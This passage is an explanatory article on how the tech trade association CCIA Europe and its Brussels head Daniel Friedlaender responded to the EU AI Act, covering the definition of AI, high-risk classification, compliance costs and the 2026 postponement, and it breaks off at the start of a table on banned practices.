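# CCIA Europe and Daniel Friedlaender on the EU AI Act: responses to the 2021 proposal and Parliament's 2023 amendments

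## CCIA Europe, its spokespeople and the two texts they answered

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In between, companies, governments and campaign groups argued over how the law should define AI and which uses it should restrict or ban. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they also argued over whether the law should regulate the general-purpose models behind such products.

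CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), took part in that argument from the start, responding chiefly to two texts. It welcomed the basic design of the Commission's April 2021 draft (the 2021 proposal) but asked for changes to the detail. It objected far more sharply to the amended version that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 (Parliament's position). Daniel Friedlaender, who now leads the office, arrived in September 2023, after both texts were public, so other people made most of CCIA Europe's statements about them.

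### The association and its members

CCIA is a not-for-profit trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, founded in 1972 with its main office in Washington. It lobbies governments, goes to court over laws that affect the industry and publishes economic research. CCIA says its members employ more than 1.6 million people. Its small Brussels office opened in 2009. *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, a LobbyFacts data card drawn from the EU's lobby register, shows four full-time lobbyists and declared costs of €400,000 to €499,999 for 2018, though LobbyFacts flags the cost figure as possibly too high. The card also lists 49 meetings with the Commission up to September 2021.

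In January 2021, three months before the proposal, CCIA listed 27 members on its homepage. They included Amazon, Facebook (now Meta) and Google, which all develop large AI models, as well as Intel, Samsung, Twitter, Uber and the self-driving car company Waymo. A few members were European, such as BT and the Finnish delivery company Wolt. Apple and Microsoft were not on the list, but Apple had joined by December 2023, when *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023) named it as a member alongside Google, Meta and Amazon.

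The law affected these companies in several ways. The Act separates the provider, which develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses a system in its own work (the 2021 proposal said "user"). Google and Amazon are providers when they sell AI services to other businesses and deployers when they run AI in their own operations. Uber and Wolt, which direct drivers and couriers by software, had reason to follow the rules on managing workers. Larger companies also faced larger potential fines, because the proposal set the ceiling as a share of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €6 billion. Parliament's 2023 amendments on general-purpose models and the recommender systems of the biggest social media platforms covered core products of CCIA's largest members.

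CCIA Europe seldom based its arguments on those members' costs. It spoke mostly of European developers, who it said would lose ground to foreign rivals or leave Europe. Some who represent such developers disagreed. After negotiators struck a deal in December 2023, Jeannette Gorzala, vice president of the European AI Forum, a body for local AI entrepreneurs, argued that the deal's provisions for smaller firms would strengthen Europe's start-ups, as Meyer reported. CCIA's members would bear much of the burden it described, so its claims about that burden are informed but not impartial.

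### How the EU makes a law, and what the Commission proposed

Only the Commission can draft an EU law of this kind. The draft then goes to the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states' governments. Both amend the draft and must agree on the same text. Each first settles its own version, then their negotiators meet with the Commission in a trilogue to produce a final text, which Parliament and the Council each vote on.

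According to Clifford Chance's timeline, the Council adopted its position on the AI Act (formally its "general approach") in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, and the trilogue began. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, which Parliament approved on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May 2024. A trade association can press for changes at each of these stages, and CCIA Europe timed most of its statements to the votes and negotiating rounds.

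The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. The table follows the account in eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*.

| Level of risk | Treatment under the 2021 proposal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ban | "Social scoring" of people by governments |
| High | Strict requirements before the system reaches the market | Systems in critical infrastructure, border control or the courts |
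| Limited | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Chatbots |
| Minimal | No new duties | Spam filters |

Most of the proposal's requirements applied to high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it played a safety role in a product that EU law already regulated, as software for robot-assisted surgery does, or if its use fell under Annex III, the proposal's list of sensitive areas and uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider had to put it through a conformity assessment, in which the provider itself or an outside body checked that the system met the requirements. For the most serious breaches, the Commission proposed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

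Lawmakers and lobbyists call this design a risk-based approach because the duties grow with the risk of the use. The same text-analysis software would carry no new duties in a spam filter but heavy ones in a tool that ranks job applicants. CCIA Europe defended this approach at every stage and came to interpret it strictly, arguing that a particular use should trigger a duty, not the technology or the size of its maker. The final law kept the four risk levels. The European Commission's current page on the regulation, *AI Act*, still presents them as the law's basic structure, although the list of banned practices has grown to nine.

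### The first answers, 2021 and 2022

Before the proposal appeared, CCIA answered the Commission's consultations in 2020 and sent in recommendations on 31 March 2021. When the proposal was published on 21 April, CCIA issued a short statement with a comment by Christian Borggreen, then vice president and head of the Brussels office. Borggreen had joined in August 2014 from the US Mission to the EU, where he had advised American officials on digital policy, according to Bruegel's *Christian Borggreen*.

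Borggreen said that CCIA was "encouraged by the EU's risk-based approach". He hoped that lawmakers would clarify the proposal and target it more closely, "to avoid unnecessary red tape for developers and users". He added that regulation alone would not make the EU a leader in AI. He named no article that he wanted changed and gave no example of red tape, so readers can test little of what he said. The statement is still good evidence that CCIA accepted the proposal's design from the first day.

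CCIA signed a joint letter in October 2021 and published its own position paper in January 2022. Inma Perez Ruiz, a policy advisor in the Brussels office, presented the paper. In the accompanying release, she asked for more legal certainty about the scope of the bans. She also recommended using a "proper risk assessment" to determine when a particular use poses a high risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

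Borggreen spoke again on 22 April 2022, after Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the two MEPs who steered the proposal through Parliament, presented their draft report. In CCIA Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he urged lawmakers to narrow the definition of AI and avoid over-regulating "entire categories of ...". In the same release, CCIA Europe also asked them to ban a practice only where a specific use clearly violates fundamental rights, and to follow a clear method when classifying systems as high-risk. By then it had raised its main objections to the 2021 proposal, all of which concerned where to draw lines within a structure it supported.

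Borggreen was still in charge that autumn, when CCIA (2022) announced his promotion to senior vice president. He also led the office when it hired Boniface de Champris to expand its work on AI, according to PYMNTS's *CCIA Strengthens Brussels Office With New AI Pro*. De Champris came from a public affairs agency and had earlier worked in the Commission's Legal Service, according to Lexxion's *Boniface de Champris*. He joined CCIA Europe in 2023, before Parliament's votes.

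### What Parliament changed

Parliament's committees for the internal market and for civil liberties adopted a draft on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as reported in SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

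The Commission's proposal set duties for AI systems according to their use. Parliament's largest change was to add duties for the providers of foundation models, which it defined as models "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. These duties, set out in a new Article 28b, applied regardless of what a customer later did with the model. (The related term "general-purpose AI", or GPAI, covers AI that can be used for many purposes, and the final Act refers to "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models".) MEPs also lengthened the lists of banned and high-risk uses. They raised the maximum fine to €40 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*.

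CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2023), its release on the May vote, acknowledged two of Parliament's amendments as useful improvements. In the first, Parliament aligned its definition of AI with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies that sets common policy standards. The second classified a system in a listed area as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm", as Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, explained.

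In the rest of that release, CCIA Europe accused MEPs of "abandoning the risk-based structure of the Act" and objected that useful applications with little or no risk would now face strict requirements or a ban. De Champris, its policy manager, was milder in his closing comment, calling on lawmakers to maintain the risk-based approach. The same difference in tone appeared on 14 June in CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2023), the release on the plenary vote. The association wrote in the headline that lawmakers had abandoned the approach, while de Champris said only that "more work remains to be done".

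Parliament, by contrast, described its rules as risk-based. Sidley, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, wrote that Parliament had kept the Commission's approach in concept, and pointed out that a foundation model would not count as high-risk by default. Whether Parliament abandoned the risk-based approach depends on what "risk-based" means. Parliament kept the principle if it means that the heaviest duties fall on the most dangerous uses, but Article 28b broke with it if it means that no duty may attach to a technology apart from its use. CCIA Europe held the second view, and its charge of abandonment depends on it. Its complaint about the longer lists of uses is separate, because adding uses to a list still ties the duties to use.

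In July 2023, during the trilogue, CCIA Europe published its recommendations to the negotiators, *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act*. In the first heading, the association asked them to maintain a risk-based approach.

### Friedlaender's arrival

CCIA (2023) announced Friedlaender's appointment as senior vice president and head of the Brussels office on 20 September 2023. A Swiss and Canadian national, he had worked in public affairs and policy for more than twenty years. He started as a political staffer in Canada, moved to Europe to work in strategic communications and then represented the global recording industry. In 2016 the broadcaster Sky hired him to open and run its Brussels office, and while there he also chaired a European coalition of video-on-demand companies. He holds a master's degree in European politics and administration from the College of Europe and an executive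 MBA from Imperial College. He directs CCIA's advocacy across Europe, which covers AI among many other subjects. On his appointment he remarked that, coming from heavily regulated sectors, he knew that "rules should not function as an extra layer of red tape", but he did not mention the AI Act.

There is no known statement by Friedlaender on the 2021 proposal from when it was published. His CCIA biography lists no role at the association before 2023, and Borggreen spoke for the association in April 2021.

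Friedlaender's view of the proposal comes from a letter to the negotiators, CCIA Europe's *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* (2023), which he signed on 19 October 2023, a month after his appointment. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a release of 23 October, disclosed that the letter went to Parliament's team and the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council. The letter opposed asymmetric regulation, meaning rules that put extra duties only on certain providers or models, chosen by size, reach or computing power. In passing, Friedlaender wrote that the Commission's original focus on risk and use cases "remains the most effective legislative approach". That is warmer than anything Borggreen said in 2021, and the setting explains much of the difference. Borggreen was asking for improvements to a new draft, whereas Friedlaender was comparing the same draft with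 an alternative that CCIA Europe liked much less.

Both men then working on the file commented in a CCIA Europe statement the morning after negotiators reached their deal in December 2023. Friedlaender complained that "speed seems to have prevailed over quality", and de Champris said the Act lacked vision and ambition. Friedlaender still headed the office on 30 September 2026, when *CCIA Europe Strengthens Brussels Team with Three New Appointments* (Peters, 2026) quoted him under that title. The office has also kept lobbying on the law. When the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, CCIA Europe (2026) welcomed the delay and called it "the bare minimum".

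## The definition of AI and the burden of compliance

A law on AI reaches only the software that it defines as AI, and CCIA argued that the 2021 proposal drew this boundary too widely. A Council working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), reproduces the Commission's wording. Article 3(1) defined an AI system as "software that is developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches" in Annex I. The software also had to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that people had set. Annex I named three groups of techniques:

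- machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data;
- logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems, which apply specialists' rules;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which updates a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

The Commission could amend the list as technology changed. Most of the dispute was about statistics and optimisation, because companies had used both in ordinary software for decades.

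### The case for a narrower definition

CCIA made its objection in the *Joint Letter on the European Commission’s Proposal for an AI Act*, dated 4 October 2021. Nine other organisations signed it. Three of them, Delivery Platforms Europe, Move EU and Sweden's Plattformsföretagen, represent delivery, ride-hailing and other platform companies. The others were the Information Technology Industry Council, the French digital industry association AFNUM, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, the European Enterprise Alliance, Free Trade Europa and the Polish employers' union ZPP.

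The signatories called the definition "extremely broad" and asked lawmakers to distinguish AI from automated processes and "traditional software". CCIA Europe gave a similar reason for its own request of April 2022, which was to avoid "unintentionally regulating traditional technologies". The argument runs as follows:

1. The techniques in Annex I include methods that most software companies use.
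2. The areas that the proposal treats as high-risk are broad.
3. Ordinary software will therefore bear duties meant for AI, and many companies will not know whether they have to comply.

Other business groups agreed. DOT Europe (2021), which speaks for online companies, wanted to exclude purely statistical systems. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued in *Report on the definition of ‘AI’ in the EU AI Regulation* that a narrower definition would make the law better targeted and cheaper. The European Commission acknowledged in its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal that most respondents to the consultation it held in 2020, before drafting the law, wanted a "narrow, clear and precise definition".

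### A credit score and a sales forecast

A bank might score loan applicants with a simple formula that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments, using weights that a statistician has fitted to past loans. The proposal counted statistical approaches as AI, and Annex III listed creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use. The formula would therefore have been a high-risk AI system, unless a small provider had built it for its own use. The bank would have needed a risk management system, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. CCIA was right that the proposal could impose heavy duties on an old and simple technique.

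A shop owner might draw a trend line through last year's sales in a spreadsheet to predict next month's orders. Read literally, the definition might have covered this. But stock planning was not in Annex III and nobody would mistake the spreadsheet for a person, so the owner would have had no new duties and would only have needed time to check the law. The same spreadsheet would have become a high-risk system if the owner had used it to allocate tasks among staff.

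The definition therefore created a heavy burden only when combined with the list of high-risk uses. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because it applies even to companies that turn out to have no duties. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), another technology trade association, pointed out that companies would have to assess software they would not conventionally consider AI.

The Commission chose a broad definition so that it would be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) noted that most AI systems at the time were rule-based and that many combined written rules with machine learning. A definition limited to machine learning would have missed most of these systems and given providers a reason to use older techniques to avoid the law. A bank's wrongful refusal of a loan harms the applicant in the same way whether a neural network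 or a short formula made the mistake.

CCIA's best reply draws on the European Commission's own case for special rules on AI, which is that opacity, complexity, dependence on data and autonomous behaviour can threaten people's rights. A short formula is neither opaque nor autonomous, and a court or regulator can read it. But it does depend on data, so if the bank treated some groups unfairly in the past, the fitted weights can repeat that unfairness.

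The request for a narrower definition also fits awkwardly with CCIA Europe's later principles. In July 2023, CCIA Europe told the negotiators that only a "technology-neutral approach" would let AI thrive while addressing its risks. A law that exempts a credit-scoring tool because it uses statistics is not technology-neutral. CCIA Europe could answer that a law on AI has to distinguish AI from other software, and that neutrality matters only among the systems that count as AI. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the definition should exclude a tool used to decide who gets a loan.

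### The definition in the final law

Parliament's OECD-based definition, which CCIA Europe welcomed in May 2023, replaced the list of techniques in the European Commission's draft. The change brought the EU closer to an international standard, which helps companies that sell in many countries, but it did less to narrow the law. The OECD's 2019 definition, which the Commission quoted in its impact assessment, covered any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Because it listed no techniques, it could cover sales forecasting software as easily as the Commission's draft did.

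The final Article 3(1) is narrower because it requires an AI system to infer from its input how to generate its outputs. The system must also operate with some degree of autonomy. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. If the bank's staff had set the weights in the credit formula by hand, the formula would now fall outside the Act.

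In February 2025 the Commission issued non-binding guidelines on the definition, which it describes on its page *AI Act* as help in determining the law's scope. They exclude simple prediction systems whose results a basic statistical rule, such as an average of past values, could match. That should exclude most shop forecasts. The guidelines also exclude some systems built on long-established methods, such as linear and logistic regression. Banks commonly use logistic regression to fit credit scores, yet the Act still lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The guidelines therefore leave room for dispute about whether the bank's fitted formula counts as AI, a question that matters far more for the bank than for the shop.

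According to Brussels Signal's *Not so smart* (2024), CCIA Europe's officials supported the regulation in principle but still found the text "vague" after EU governments approved the final version in February 2024.

### Checks before a system goes on sale

CCIA's oldest objection to the Commission's plans was to approval before sale. The Commission had suggested in a 2020 policy paper that high-risk AI might need testing, inspection or certification before it reached the market. CCIA (2020) replied on 12 June that companies should test their own systems against EU requirements, and that authorities should step in afterwards where necessary. Borggreen warned that a "lengthy, bureaucratic approval process" could lead European start-ups to launch elsewhere. In its March 2021 recommendations, CCIA went further and cautioned against any conformity assessment requirement, arguing that it would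 delay new products.

The proposal required a conformity assessment for every high-risk system, but for most uses in Annex III the provider could carry it out alone. Under this procedure, called internal control, the provider checked its own quality management system, technical documentation and design process against the law. The main exception was remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, which needed an assessment by an outside body unless the provider had fully applied official standards. AI in regulated products needed an outside check only where the product already required one.

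This was close to what CCIA had requested in 2020, and the final Act kept the arrangement. The warning about lengthy approval therefore applied to a small part of the law. As DIGITALEUROPE stressed, self-assessment still takes work because a provider has to repeat it after any substantial change to the system. CCIA Europe has since turned its attention to who performs the outside checks. In late 2025 the Commission proposed to carry out some of them itself. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) asked that providers be free to choose another qualified body.

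### Training data, source code and monitoring

The joint letter's case was clearest on training data. It called a requirement for complete, error-free data "an impossible standard" and proposed a duty of "best efforts" instead. Article 10(3) of the proposal did require data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Article 8 softened this a little by requiring providers to take the system's intended purpose into account, but no one can show that a data set of millions of records contains no mistakes. DIGITALEUROPE added that developers sometimes deliberately train systems on flawed data so that the systems can cope with it in use.

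Lawmakers accepted the point. The final Article 10(3) requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" in view of the intended purpose, which is very close to the wording the signatories had suggested.

They were less accurate about source code. They objected to a requirement to "reveal" it to the authorities that police the market, and wanted the EU's Trade Secrets Directive to protect it. The proposal contained no general duty to hand over code. An authority had to make a reasoned request and could get access only if it needed the code to judge whether a high-risk system met the requirements. The European Commission also promised that authorities would be bound by confidentiality and that any disclosure would comply with the directive. The real dispute was over how early an authority could ask for the code. DIGITALEUROPE wanted access to be an absolute last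 resort, and the final Act comes close to that by requiring an authority to exhaust other tests and checks first, or find them insufficient.

Once a system was on sale, the proposal required its provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how it performed. The *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* objected that a supplier often cannot see how customers use its service, and raised the same problem about general-purpose programming interfaces. The difficulty is real, since a company that sells CV-screening software may never see which candidates an employer rejects. But the proposal also required users to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents to the provider, and providers had to keep logs only when the logs were under their control. The final Act keeps this division of work, so it does not make the change the letter requested.

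### Overlap with existing law

Many companies that would fall under the AI Act already had to follow data protection and product safety law. The signatories feared conflicting obligations and asked the Commission to build on the existing rules. The Commission had tried to do so. A manufacturer of a medical device with an AI component would prepare a single set of technical documents, and the existing assessment of the device would also cover the AI requirements. Banks could add the new risk management duties to the procedures that financial law already required.

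Joint paperwork does not remove conflicts between the rules themselves. DIGITALEUROPE found that, for medical software, the two laws' definitions did not match and some AI requirements might contradict existing safety requirements. This example is more specific than anything in the joint letter, and lawmakers later recognised the general problem. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, empowers the Commission to limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Lawmakers also took machinery out of the full high-risk regime because of possible overlaps, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The Commission must instead write the equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

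### What compliance costs

The joint letter and CCIA's announcements of its 2020 and 2021 submissions gave no figure for the burden, but the Commission estimated in its memorandum that the requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth around €170,000. Verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Users would spend roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, had rejected the first version of the impact assessment and approved a revised one in March 2021.

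Industry groups now cite much higher costs. In the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* of 19 March 2026, they said a small or medium-sized company that develops a high-risk system could face an initial cost of up to €319,000, plus up to €150,000 a year, and attributed these figures to the Commission's analysis. They also cited studies that put the initial cost at €600,000, including certification and staff.

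These figures measure different things. The 2021 estimate is an average for one system, and the Commission believed that many careful companies already met the proposed requirements. The €319,000 figure is an upper limit for a smaller company. Building a quality management system from scratch has a large fixed cost, which a big company can spread over many products. DIGITALEUROPE conceded that large companies might withstand the impact. The cost argument is therefore strongest for small developers of high-risk systems and much weaker for CCIA's largest members.

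### The delay of 2026

The Act was due to apply to the high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates as part of its "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the law. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA welcomed the delay but called for "bolder" action.

The Commission proposed 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products, but wanted the power to bring the rules into force sooner. In January 2026, CCIA Europe called the two dates appropriate and asked lawmakers to fix them, since companies could not plan around a deadline that might move. MEPs adopted the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the original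 deadline. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), which Tristan Marcelin of Parliament's research service updated in October, lists both dates.

CCIA Europe got less of what it wanted on other points. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), its release on the May deal, it regretted that providers would still have to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. It had also sought an extra year for the duty to label AI-generated content, but lawmakers gave only some providers more time, until 2 December 2026, and only for systems already on the market. De Champris found it "disappointing to see so much effort and political grandstanding yield so few results".

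The reasons for the delay support part of the industry's case. Lawmakers acknowledged in the new regulation that the burden was "heavier than expected". They blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, not the definition of AI or the requirements themselves. Standards matter because a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. Marcelin recounts that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. DIGITALEUROPE had warned in August 2021 that some requirements would be hard to implement without standards, and had asked for a longer transition.

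Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, shares CCIA Europe's disappointment. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she judged the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had merely bought time. Others worry about what may happen in the meantime. One critic told Euronews that, under the Commission's proposals, someone could miss out on a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. Data protection law still applies to such decisions, but the AI Act's high-risk duties for credit scoring will not begin until December 2027.

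## Which uses should count as high-risk or be banned

Parliament's position lengthened the lists of high-risk and banned uses, but it also made it easier for harmless systems to avoid the high-risk rules. CCIA Europe welcomed that change and opposed most of the additions. In May and July 2023, it argued largely from examples of everyday products that it said the new wording would cover. The legal text supports some of those examples much better than others.

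### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the 2021 proposal classified a system as high-risk based on either its role in a regulated product or its use. The first ground applied only where existing safety law required an outside body to check the product. For the second, Annex III listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Every system intended for a listed use was high-risk, however small its part in the final decision.

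The *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* criticized the term "safety component" as "open to interpretation". The term covered any part whose failure would endanger people or property, and the letter asked lawmakers to tie it to existing product laws. For products, the condition about outside checks already limited the problem. But Annex III also used the term for road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, with no such condition. A water company could fairly ask whether software that schedules pumps to save electricity was a safety component, since a bad schedule might leave a hospital without water.

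Parliament tied the definition to the listed product laws, as the signatories had asked, and removed the reference to property. The Act adopted in 2024 reversed both changes but kept Parliament's addition of critical digital infrastructure, which matters to CCIA members with large cloud businesses. Parliament's example was the fire alarm controls of a cloud computing centre.

Parliament's more important change to Article 6 was the "significant risk" test for listed uses. Parliament defined significance by the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the harm, and by whether it could affect one person, many people or a particular group (EUR-Lex). A mild harm that was likely to affect a whole group for years could therefore qualify. The Council had proposed a different filter, exempting systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. CCIA Europe wanted to keep both filters.

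This explains why, on 11 May 2023, CCIA Europe praised the higher threshold but argued that the longer lists would put European developers at a disadvantage to foreign ones. The claim about foreign rivals is weak, because the Act covers anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. CCIA Europe made a better argument in July, when it said the test would give companies certainty only if Annex III was clear and the Commission published guidelines on concrete cases.

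### The duty to notify authorities

Under Parliament's text, a provider that considered its listed system harmless had to send the national authority a reasoned notification. The authority then had three months to object. A provider that misclassified a system and put it on the market before the three months ran out could face a fine.

CCIA Europe strongly opposed this duty to notify the authorities and wanted notification to be voluntary. It compared the procedure to marketing authorisation, which EU law reserves for exceptional products such as medicines, and predicted that notifications would overload the authorities and end in deadlock.

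The comparison with medicines fails on the main point, because a company cannot sell a medicine until a regulator approves it, whereas Parliament wrote in a recital that providers could market their systems at any time after notifying. A one-page summary could be enough, and a product would not have been blocked if an overloaded authority failed to reply. But the threat of a fine gave cautious companies a reason to wait the full three months, so CCIA Europe had grounds to expect some delay.

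CCIA Europe also argued that high penalties already gave providers a strong incentive to classify their systems correctly. But penalties deter misclassification only if someone is likely to discover it, and an authority is unlikely to check a system it doesn't know exists.

The final Act drops the notification duty and keeps a version of the test. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

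- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. For other listed systems, the provider decides whether the exemption applies. This spares providers the three-month review, as CCIA Europe wanted, but they must still document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Lawmakers kept the registration duty when they amended the Act in 2026.

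The guidelines that CCIA Europe had called essential were due by 2 February 2026 under the Act, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption strictly. A provider cannot avoid high-risk status just by adding a human reviewer. If several linked modules together serve a listed purpose, the Commission treats them as one system, even if some of them would be exempt alone. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding, though it expects national authorities to follow them. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 (*Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*).

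### Call centres, rail rosters and ride-hailing

In 2021 the Commission listed AI for "task allocation" at work as high-risk, without qualification. The signatories of the joint letter, who included several platform associations, replied that digital marketplaces depend on algorithms to create earning opportunities in real time. They asked the Commission to consider whether restricting this use was worth the loss of flexible work. High-risk status would not have stopped platforms from assigning jobs by software, but the wording was broad, since even a program that gives the next delivery to the next free courier allocates tasks.

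Parliament narrowed the entry to task allocation "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", and the Council used similar wording. CCIA Europe still found this too broad. Its examples were a call centre that routes calls to workers by language or location, and a railway company that schedules staff by their preferences.

A language skill is plausibly a personal characteristic, so Annex III would probably have covered the call centre's software. It is less clear whether a stated preference for early shifts is one. In either case, the significant-risk test would still have applied. Sending a French-speaking caller to a French-speaking agent harms nobody, so the provider could have notified the authority and carried on. CCIA Europe overlooked this when it wrote that such uses would be "unintendedly classified as high-risk", although it had praised the test earlier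 in the same paper. In the railway example, rostering software that only follows workers' wishes is harmless, but software that also decides who gets fewer hours affects people's income.

CCIA Europe objected mainly to the word "behaviour", which it said could include a person's movement or location. A ride-hailing service cannot work without knowing where its drivers are. CCIA Europe proposed "performance" instead, but that change would have protected more than the use of location. For example, a platform that offered fewer rides to drivers who often log off early could argue that it was judging their behaviour, not their performance. Parliament wanted to cover such cases. In its recital, it warned that these systems could affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights, and it expressly included people who work through platforms.

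CCIA Europe also feared overlap with the Platform Work Directive, then still under negotiation, which contained similar duties on transparency and human oversight. That concern was reasonable for Uber or Wolt, but it did not justify narrowing the entry for call centres and railways, because the directive covers only platform work.

The final Act keeps the word "behaviour", and its rule on profiling may leave some companies worse off than Parliament's text would have. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as work performance, preferences, location or movements. A call centre that assigns calls by agents' recorded language skills does not evaluate anyone, so it can probably claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. A delivery platform probably cannot claim it if it uses past trips to predict which courier will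 be fastest, because that evaluates the couriers' work performance.

The 2026 draft guidelines give platforms little relief. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the examples under this entry focus on tools that allocate work, set pay or assess performance, among others. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, advises that freelancers and independent contractors count as workers under the entry, regardless of how they are described in their contracts.

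### Overlap with the laws on large platforms

Parliament deliberately added the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to Annex III. These systems choose which posts and videos each user sees. The entry applied to platforms that the EU had designated as "very large" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms. The DSA sets the threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

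CCIA Europe replied that recommender systems only personalise what people see and do not in themselves pose a significant risk. It noted that the DSA already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their recommender systems, and that the Commission alone enforces those duties. It also rejected size as a criterion, writing that a system "is either high-risk, or it is not".

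Parliament answered most of this in a recital. It argued that such platforms have so many users that they can strongly influence online safety, public opinion and elections. It saw the two laws as complementary. The DSA requires a platform to assess the effects of its service, while the AI Act would have set technical requirements for the system itself, such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Parliament also proposed that the authorities designated under the DSA enforce the new entry, which would have reduced the risk of conflicting decisions.

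The objection to size is weak here because a recommender system's reach is part of its risk. A biased system with 100 million users can shift public debate in a way that the same system with 1,000 users cannot. CCIA Europe also weakened its claim of low risk by arguing that platforms need recommender systems to keep content suitable for children and to prevent malicious activity. If a system protects children, its failure can harm them. The argument about overlap with the DSA is stronger, because platforms had only just begun to prepare for that law and nobody yet knew how well it would work. Lawmakers left recommender systems out of the final Annex III.

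CCIA Europe lost a similar argument about elections. Parliament had listed as high-risk AI intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people cast their ballots, except for tools that only help to organise a campaign. CCIA Europe asked lawmakers to delete the entry, arguing that the DSA and a planned law on political advertising already dealt with the problem, but it stayed in the final Act. Those laws leave a gap. A party could run a persuasive chatbot on its own website, where the DSA's duties for very large platforms would not apply, and a law on advertising transparency does not require anyone to test the chatbot before use.

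Parliament also wanted "gatekeepers", the large companies that the EU designates under its Digital Markets Act, to register every high-risk system before using it. CCIA Europe objected that this would burden companies only because of their size. This objection is stronger here than for recommender systems, because a gatekeeper's CV-screening tool is no more dangerous than the same tool at another large employer. In Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*, 115 civil society organisations argued that all deployers should register, because the public could not otherwise find out where, by whom and for what purpose high-risk systems were being used. The final Act requires registration only from deployers that are public bodies and lets others register voluntarily, according to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

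On credit scoring, CCIA Europe asked lawmakers only to keep Parliament's exception for systems that detect financial fraud, which they did. The amendment that introduced this exception also removed the 2021 proposal's exemption for small providers that build credit-scoring systems for their own use. CCIA Europe's paper did not object to the removal, although the group often spoke for small developers.

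### Testing the bans

The 2021 proposal banned four practices, and Parliament's position banned nine. The additions included software that predicts crimes by profiling people, and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. In July 2023, CCIA Europe concentrated on three bans that involve biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as a face or voice. It did not challenge the bans on crime prediction or facial image collection.

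| Practice | 2021 proposal | Parliament's position | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
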